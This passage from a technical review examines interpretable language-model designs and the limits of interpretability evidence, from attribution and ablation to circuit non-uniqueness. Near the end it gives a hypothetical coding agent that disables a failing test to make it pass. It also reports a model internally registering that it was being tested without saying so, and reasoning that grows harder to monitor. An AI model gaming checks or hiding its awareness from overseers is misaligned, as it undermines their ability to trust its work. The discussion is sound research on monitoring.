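Standard diffusion models let every token attend to every other, so changing one token means recomputing the whole text. Steerling divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens, and each token can attend only to its own block and earlier ones. The model can therefore store its results for finished blocks, much as an ordinary language model does for earlier tokens. A method called block diffusion uses the same attention pattern but trains on a masked copy and a clean copy of each text together. Steerling uses only the masked copy, which roughly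 halves the compute needed for training.

Having built a model that can handle missing words, Madsen and colleagues attribute outputs with a less direct method, integrated gradients. It moves the embedding $T_i$ of a word from the mask's embedding $T_{\text{mask}}$ to its real value in $S$ small steps and averages the gradients of the score along the way:

$$\phi_i = (T_i - T_{\text{mask}}) \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla \ell_y\!\left(T_{\text{mask}} + \tfrac{s}{S}(T_i - T_{\text{mask}})\right).$$

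The paper says that the model was trained on the states along this path, but it was trained only on the two ends, "river" and the mask, and never on a vector that is 40% "river". The paper gives an example of these attributions but no numerical test. An obvious test would be to mask each word and compare the actual change with $\phi_i$, especially since the paper's definition of a faithful attribution requires it to predict such changes.

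Masking also measures only part of a word's importance, because the mask still indicates that a word belongs there, and the model may be able to predict it. If the previous sentence is about a river, hiding "river" in "The river bank" may change little.

### Steering by concept

To steer Steerling towards a concept, a user adds that concept's vector to the residual stream at the unfilled positions, from a chosen layer upwards. Later layers process the change, so the exact split of the score doesn't predict the outcome. To suppress a concept, the user subtracts its vector and also lowers the scores of words that the concept promotes.

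Madsen and colleagues tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
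| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The second stage therefore included short phases that injected concepts and trained the model to respond to them. Steering now expresses a concept more strongly than prompting the earlier model did, but the writing is worse, and the combined scores are about equal. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary transformer steered with vectors found after training, so it doesn't show what the built-in concepts add.

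### Performance and scale

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the research, compares Steerling with older open models of similar size. The last column comes from the full paper and covers versions tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Training compute | Average on 7 tests | Average on 6 tests, tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
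| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs says Steerling scores within about 10% of these models on average and outperforms those trained with comparable compute. The first claim roughly holds for the base models, but the tuned version scores about 26% below the average of its peers. LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model, is a clear exception to the second claim, since it scored ten points higher than Steerling with about twice the compute.

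These models also differ in their training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the concepts. Some of Steerling's problems had other causes. Pretraining gradually increased the share of masked tokens until the model had little context left to learn from, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The second stage, with lighter masking and better data, raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

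A fairer test of the concepts compares small models trained with and without the module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small, fixed amount to the loss across three orders of magnitude of compute. However, the budgets in their appendix span only a factor of about 50, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and the compute ranges for the two kinds of model overlap by only about a factor of ten. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest budget, and they report no version of it without concepts.

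The difference also varied with compute. Loss fell faster in the models with concepts, probably because the module takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one and only 4% in Steerling. The penalty didn't appear to grow in the experiments, but they don't establish how large it is at eight billion parameters. A formula fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but the actual loss was 2.72.

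The stronger claim is that models become easier to understand as they grow. In the small models, four measures improved with compute: the concept loss, the separation between named and unnamed concepts, the share of the score that goes through concepts, and the match between concept vectors and names. Training directly targets the first three, so some improvement is expected. Steerling-8B did slightly worse than predicted on the share (0.876 against 0.915) and the match (3.77 against 3.87). On separation, where lower is better, it scored 1.55, between the 2.16 and 0.62 predicted by two different formulas, and instruction tuning later raised this to 2.86. All four measures concern the concept module, so they don't test whether the layers below it become easier to read.

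### Prototypes instead of names

PRISM, a related design from Harvard University and Guide Labs, explains predictions through training examples. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, use learned vectors called prototypes to split the final vector $z_t$:

$$z_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\,p_i + r_t.$$

The activation $a_{t,i}$ is the cosine similarity between $z_t$ and prototype $p_i$. The model sets negative activations to zero and keeps only the few largest. Multiplying by the scoring matrix splits each token's score into contributions from the active prototypes and the remainder $r_t$. As in Steerling, these contributions add up exactly to the score because the remainder is defined as whatever the prototypes leave out.

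Training also pulls each prototype towards the vector of a real token in the training text, and each token's vector towards its nearest prototype. A person can then look up the passages closest to an active prototype. For "flooded", these might be other sentences about rivers after heavy rain. A language model writes short labels for the prototypes after training.

Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models, and in some cases matched or exceeded it. The researchers could also trace outputs to training data about 500 times faster than methods that use the gradients of an ordinary model. These traces may be inaccurate, because a passage can lie close to a prototype without having caused the prediction. Steerling can also retrieve similar training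 passages, but Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that those passages influenced the output.

The similarity between a token's vector and its nearest prototype averaged 0.87 to 0.98. At 0.87, the part of the vector not captured by this prototype is still about half as long as the whole vector. Other active prototypes can capture some of that part, and the remainder covers the rest.

The Prototype Transformer, from the Vienna University of Technology and the University of Oxford, uses prototypes inside every layer, in place of self-attention. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, give each layer 32 prototypes, and each prototype controls a channel. Every word divides its output among the channels according to how well it matches their prototypes. At position $i$, channel $k$ holds a weighted average of what earlier positions wrote:

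$$c_{k,i} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}\, V x_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}}.$$

Here $w_{jk}$ is the share that word $j$ writes to channel $k$, $V$ is a learned matrix, and $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old information fades. Suppose "river" writes 0.8 to a channel, "bank" writes 0.2, and $\beta_k$ is 0.5. At the position after "bank", "river" has a weight of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and "bank" has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so "river" makes up two thirds of the channel if we ignore "The".

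An attention head could pick out "river" alone, but this model can select only among channels when it processes a later word. If a channel mixes unrelated meanings, the average blurs them, and Yordanov and colleagues argue that this pushes each channel to specialize. They report prototypes for concepts that people can name, such as "woman", and say that editing prototypes changes specific behaviors with little effect on perplexity.

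The channels also limit how much the model can carry forward. In the largest comparison, the Prototype Transformer's perplexity was 29.5, against 25.8 for a transformer with ordinary attention, although a language model judge preferred the Prototype Transformer's writing. In smaller models, extending the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the ordinary transformer's perplexity from 62.7 to 61.9 but raised the Prototype Transformer's from 80.7 to 83.0.

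The channels aren't tied to individual tokens either. In the first two layers, each word's contribution already includes information from the four words before it, and ordinary feed-forward layers then process the channels' output.

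## What tests on these models can and cannot show

Suppose Steerling-8B gives "flooded" a high probability after "The river bank", and someone says this is because the model represents flooding. They could mean that its vectors contain information about flooding, that a flooding component raised the word's score, that the prediction would change without that component, or that the model reached "flooded" through the steps they describe. These claims need different evidence, but researchers often present evidence for a weaker claim as if it supported a stronger one.

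### Information is present

A probe that recovers a fact from a vector shows that the vector contains the fact, but in a transformer this is a weak result. Brunner and colleagues trained classifiers to identify an input token from BERT's vector at the same position, and they mostly succeeded, though less well in the upper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that different texts lead to different internal states, so a powerful enough probe could recover anything that follows from the text. For example, it could detect whether a sentence has an even number of letters, though the model may never use that fact.

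Limiting the probe helps, but nobody has found a principled limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes several attempts to find one, such as checking how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and says the debate was never settled.

The Jacobian lens avoids this problem because it isn't trained, so it can't learn a task of its own. But a word missing from its list may still be represented in the vector. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy derivatives from some text positions corrupt the lens's average. Their improved lens groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, so the original lens must have missed some of them.

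An architectural constraint can prove that information is absent, which no probe or lens can do. For example, MemoryLLM's table entry for "bank" can't contain anything about "river".

### A component contributed

An attribution can divide a score exactly among components and still show little about the model, as in Steerling. The shares become evidence about the model when they predict something else, such as the effect of removing a component.

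The longest dispute about how much each word contributes to a prediction is over whether attention weights measure it. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on several language tasks in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different sets of weights could lead to the same prediction.

An attention head can produce the same output from different attention weights. Suppose each value vector is a single number, 0 for "The", 1 for "river" and 2 for "bank". If the head puts all its weight on "river", it outputs 1. If it puts half on "The" and half on "bank", it also outputs 1, with no weight on "river". Brunner and colleagues proved that a head's output does not uniquely determine its attention weights when the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions. Heads typically have 64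 or 128 dimensions, so this usually applies to texts of more than 128 tokens.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Someone who changes the weights of a finished model hasn't shown that training could have produced those weights. They proposed four tests:

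- comparing learned weights with uniform ones;
- measuring how much the weights vary between random seeds;
- freezing the weights and using them in a simpler diagnostic model;
- training a whole model to make the same predictions with different weights.

The last test could produce misleading attention weights, but they did badly in the diagnostic model. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not ruled out attention as a useful explanation.

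Both papers mainly concern recurrent networks with one attention layer, where each weight applies to a position that mostly represents one word. In the upper layers of a transformer, each position represents a mixture of words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using methods designed to identify which input words mattered, such as gradients. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks where attention weights agreed with other importance measures, and concluded from experiments with people that attention still couldn't serve as an explanation. However, they measured trust and reliance, which can be low for an accurate explanation and high for a false one. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the dispute as unlikely to end soon.

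More recent work tries to explain attention weights. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced this drop to features for harm in the keys and for refusal in the queries, which together reduced attention to the correct answer. The attention weights helped them decide where to look, but the evidence for this explanation came from suppressing one refusal feature, which raised accuracy to 93%.

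Some constrained designs remove part of the ambiguity in attention weights. In the Dual-Stream Transformer's frozen mode, an attention weight on "river" refers only to that word's embedding. In a Transformer Program, most heads copy a single value, so a blend of values from other words cannot replace it. Neither constraint explains why a head attends to a particular word.

### A component matters

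Removing a component shows whether the model depends on it, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. When Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a word's score, the score fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components received different inputs and compensated for the rest. On 11 to 28% of predictions, depending on the model, removing more components restored an answer that removing fewer had changed.

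Results also depend on what is measured. Removing components shrinks the final vector, and the rescaling step then enlarges every word's score. Oskin therefore measured the predicted word's lead over its closest rival, which doesn't change when all scores rise equally. In some models, using this lead instead of the raw score changed whether a removal appeared to help or hurt in up to 45% of cases.

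A researcher who removes a component must also choose a value to replace it with. Oskin compared zero, the component's average value, and its value on another text. The choice made little difference when Oskin removed a few components from an otherwise intact model. It matters much more when a researcher keeps a small circuit and replaces everything else, which is one reason for the dispute over circuits in weight-sparse transformers.

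Replacing a component's value with its value from another text tests a more specific claim than removing the component does. If a component represents "single quote", giving it the value from a double-quoted string should change which mark closes the string. Removing the component could disrupt the output for many reasons.

In a Backpack, the network that computes the weights doesn't read the sense vectors, so nothing can compensate for a deleted sense within the same prediction. Each candidate word's score changes by exactly what that sense contributed. Deleting a sense therefore gives much stronger evidence than the same experiment in an ordinary transformer, but only about the sense vectors.

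### The stated mechanism is the real one

Two circuits can give the same answers by different steps. Suppose both compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs $x$ and $y$ is 1. Circuit A checks whether at least one input is 1 ($a_1$) and whether both are ($a_2$), and outputs 1 if $a_1$ is 1 and $a_2$ is 0. Circuit B checks whether only $x$ is 1 ($b_1$) and whether only $y$ is 1 ($b_2$), and outputs 1 if either is true.

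| $x$ | $y$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping an internal value can tell the circuits apart, although no test of inputs and outputs can. Suppose we run each circuit on (1, 1) but give its first unit the value it has on (1, 0). In circuit A, $a_1$ stays at 1 and the output stays at 0. In circuit B, $b_1$ changes from 0 to 1, and so does the output.

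This works because the units of both circuits already have labels. In a neural network, the researcher has to find the units and label them, and several choices may pass the same test. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $x + y$ outputs 0, 1 or 2. If outputs above 0.5 count as "on", the neuron detects that at least one input is 1, but with a cutoff of 1.5 it detects that both are.

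In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 labellings each in which the neurons behaved like consistent logic gates. They also started with two possible algorithms and searched for neurons that matched their steps. They found 159 matches that passed every swapping test, including some for each algorithm.

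Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts make the disagreement look worse than it would be in practice, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a conflicting explanation. They acknowledge that tiny networks may differ from language models, but argue that anyone who claims the problem disappears at scale would need to show why. Oskin's results suggest that it doesn't disappear entirely, since different searches sometimes found sufficient sets with no components in common. Choosing the smallest circuit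 doesn't resolve the disagreement, because several circuits can tie for smallest, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and how to change it. They cite an exchange in which Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping internal values can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues answered, among other points, that the resulting explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model. This defence is reasonable for steering a model on familiar inputs but weaker for safety, where the concern is what the model will do in untested situations. Two explanations that match on every test so far may differ in those situations.

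### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter and colleagues studied what happens when researchers can also choose how to translate a network's vectors into an algorithm's variables. The usual method applies a reversible function $\phi$ to a hidden vector $h$, replaces some coordinates of the result with those from another input $h'$, and translates back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h),\ \phi(h'))\big).$$

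If the network then gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap, the algorithm passes. Researchers normally restrict $\phi$ to rotations and reflections, which preserve straight lines. Without such a restriction, Sutter and colleagues proved, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
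- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

In the proof, $\phi$ can act as an enormous lookup table. Because every input has its own hidden vector, $\phi$ can identify both inputs in a swap. It can then determine the algorithm's answer itself and supply a new vector that makes the network output that answer.

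Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second assumption for transformers, although computers store numbers with limited precision. The third may fail in theory for some language models, but Sutter and colleagues expect it to hold in practice.

They also trained such translations on language models. In one task, the model reads about two friends, Juana and Kristi, who found a mango. The text ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose the right one. With a flexible $\phi$, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. It also matched two small trained models that couldn't do the task, though less closely.

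The best reply comes from the same paper, where the match broke down when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared while $\phi$ was being fitted. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new cases, so testing on new names can expose a translation that memorises. Restricting $\phi$ to rotations and reflections also helped, since the match then improved roughly as the model learned the task. But this restriction assumes that the model stores its variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that assumption in general, and recommend deciding case by case.

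An architecture can limit how a model's internal states may be interpreted. In a Transformer Program, each variable has its own slot and a fixed set of values, so nobody has to search for a way to translate activations into variables. Fixing the units alone doesn't rule out competing explanations, since many of those that Méloux and colleagues found used individual neurons as they were. A Transformer Program also fixes the values, and its explanation is the complete program instead of a selected circuit. It still has to be shown that the extracted code matches the trained model and that people can understand the code.

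### Readability scores can reward bad models

Oskin trained the same 12-layer model eight times, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data. Five runs succeeded. The score in the table measures how well a neuron's weights reveal the eight tokens that activate it most. The last column gives an estimate of how many independent directions, out of 768, the token vectors occupy in the early layers.

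| Run | Perplexity | Readability score | Directions in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five successful runs | 19.0–19.7 | 33.6–38.4% | 98–107 |
| Failed run 1 | 21.6 | 48.7% | 46 |
| Failed run 2 | 24.4 | 40.7% | 41 |
| Failed run 3 | 39.5 | 49.2% | 30 |

Every failed run scored as more readable than every successful one. The token vectors in the failed runs varied less, which made it easier to predict what a neuron would respond to. In two of these runs, the vectors in one layer had collapsed to about one or two directions.

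Another score measured how strongly each neuron's response concentrated on its best label. A model that had almost collapsed to a single direction scored 16.9 times chance, but its 1,536 neurons shared only nine labels, fewer than random labelling would have produced.

The internal representations of a failed run can use very few directions or very many. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes nine runs with identical settings, four of which produced unusable models. One of the four collapsed almost to a single direction in its early layers, while another spread over more than 130 in the middle of the network. Prediction quality is therefore a better check for failure than the number of directions.

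The method used to rank tokens can also change how models compare. Oskin ranked tokens first by how strongly they activate a neuron on average, and then by how consistently they rank near the top across texts. Switching to the second method lowered the ordinary model's score by 17.8 percentage points, but that of a model with bounded "and" and "and not" units by only 1.7. As a result, the bounded model went from about a third more readable than the ordinary model to about twice as readable.

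In Oskin's work on bounded attention values, models with every head bounded had many selective channels but did worse on LAMBADA. Some of the selectivity could therefore come from a weaker model having less to represent. Comparing models with equal loss, over several runs each, would help rule this out.

### Computation can move into the free part

Training rewards good predictions, and a constraint restricts only some of the ways to make them. If the free part of a model can do the same work, nothing in the prediction loss favours the constrained part. Suppose the score of a word is $C(x) + F(x)$, where $C$ is the constrained contribution and $F$ the free one. If training replaces $C$ with some other function $C'$, the free part can compensate:

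$$C'(x) + \big[F(x) + C(x) - C'(x)\big] = C(x) + F(x).$$

The loss is the same for every such split, including one where $C'$ is zero. A free part with limited capacity can't always compensate, and a penalty or dropout on the free part can give some splits a lower training loss than others. Steerling uses both approaches. Even so, having a readable path doesn't show that the model relies on it. When Cruz and Aji added sense vectors to a finished model, for example, the new path contributed less than 2% of the output.

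Oskin met a related kind of resistance when trying to make the layers of an ordinary transformer represent words in the same way. A training penalty brought the layers' directions closer together, but they stopped about 14 degrees apart, and at the strongest setting performance on LAMBADA fell by up to 48%. Oskin then changed the architecture, adding a learned rotation after each layer that was meant to cancel the layer's own. Perplexity rose roughly tenfold, and the layers' own rotation increased. This shows that the rest of a network can adapt in ways that defeat a constraint, but it doesn't show that computation moved to a particular place.

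The natural test is to hold the constrained part fixed, vary the free part, and measure how much the prediction changes. Let $c(x)$ be the constrained quantities for a text $x$, $f(x)$ the free ones, and $p(c, f)$ the resulting prediction. Taking the free part from a second text $x'$ gives

$$\Delta_{\text{free}} = \operatorname{mean}_{x,\,x'}\ D\big(p(c(x), f(x)),\ p(c(x), f(x'))\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two predictions. The reverse experiment keeps $f(x)$ and takes $c$ from the second text. If the readable part carries the prediction, changing it should have a large effect, and changing the free part should have a small one.

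A reader who sees only the concepts in Steerling can predict the wrong word. Suppose the concepts favour "flooded" over "loan" by 1 point and the remainder adds 2 more. If these are the only candidates, "flooded" has a probability of 95%. Replacing the remainder with one from a text about mortgages, which favours "loan" by 3 points, lowers that probability to 12%, even though the concepts haven't changed.

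Three problems need care:

- A mixture of two unrelated texts may be unlike anything the model has processed, so it is better to choose pairs of texts whose constrained parts already match.
- Concept leakage can hide from the test, because the leaked information stays in the fixed numbers unless the researcher rounds them.
- The result depends on where one draws the boundary. A Backpack's senses and weights together determine its output completely, so the test is informative only if the weights count as part of the free part.

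Two experiments on earlier designs come close to this test. One gave a Backpack's senses equal weights, and the other removed a Dual-Stream Transformer's context stream. The first did far more damage. But neither equal weights nor an empty stream is a value the free part would normally have.

### From one prediction to a plan

A language model that solves a hard problem may write thousands of tokens. Its probability for the whole text is a product of single predictions, so its logarithm is a sum:

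$$\log p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Even a perfect explanation of every prediction would be incomplete, because each prediction takes as given earlier text that the model itself wrote. Suppose a coding agent decides to make a failing test pass by disabling it. It writes a comment about a "temporary workaround", and a few lines later writes the command that skips the test. An attribution for the command might give most of the credit to the word "workaround". That would be correct for this prediction, but it would not explain the decision to disable the test, which came before the comment.

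Some parts of a plan may also have little effect on the next word. In the couplet about the carrot, Claude had active features for "rabbit" at the line break, several words before it wrote the word. An explanation of only the first word of the new line might leave them out. Length is also a problem. If eight components are enough to produce each token, explaining a 10,000-token answer token by token would take 80,000 entries, none of which would describe what the model was trying to do.

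Until recently, researchers could often rely on the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team expects this to become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking networks down into components and describing how they interact. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months, including tools that monitor a model's internal activations directly. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

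Natural language autoencoders, one of the newer tools, describe a model's internal states in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation vector into text and another to reconstruct the vector from that text. A sentence can express a suspicion or an intention that a list of words or neurons would miss. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a description alone is evidence only that the information is present in the activation. The researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

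Tests on readable architectures have so far shown little about whether these models plan. The interpretability tests on Backpacks, Steerling and the other designs cover only single predictions or short continuations. To test for a plan, researchers would need to change a represented goal early in a long task and check whether many later steps changed to fit it, including steps that use none of the same words. The rabbit experiment made this kind of change, but only for one line of verse.
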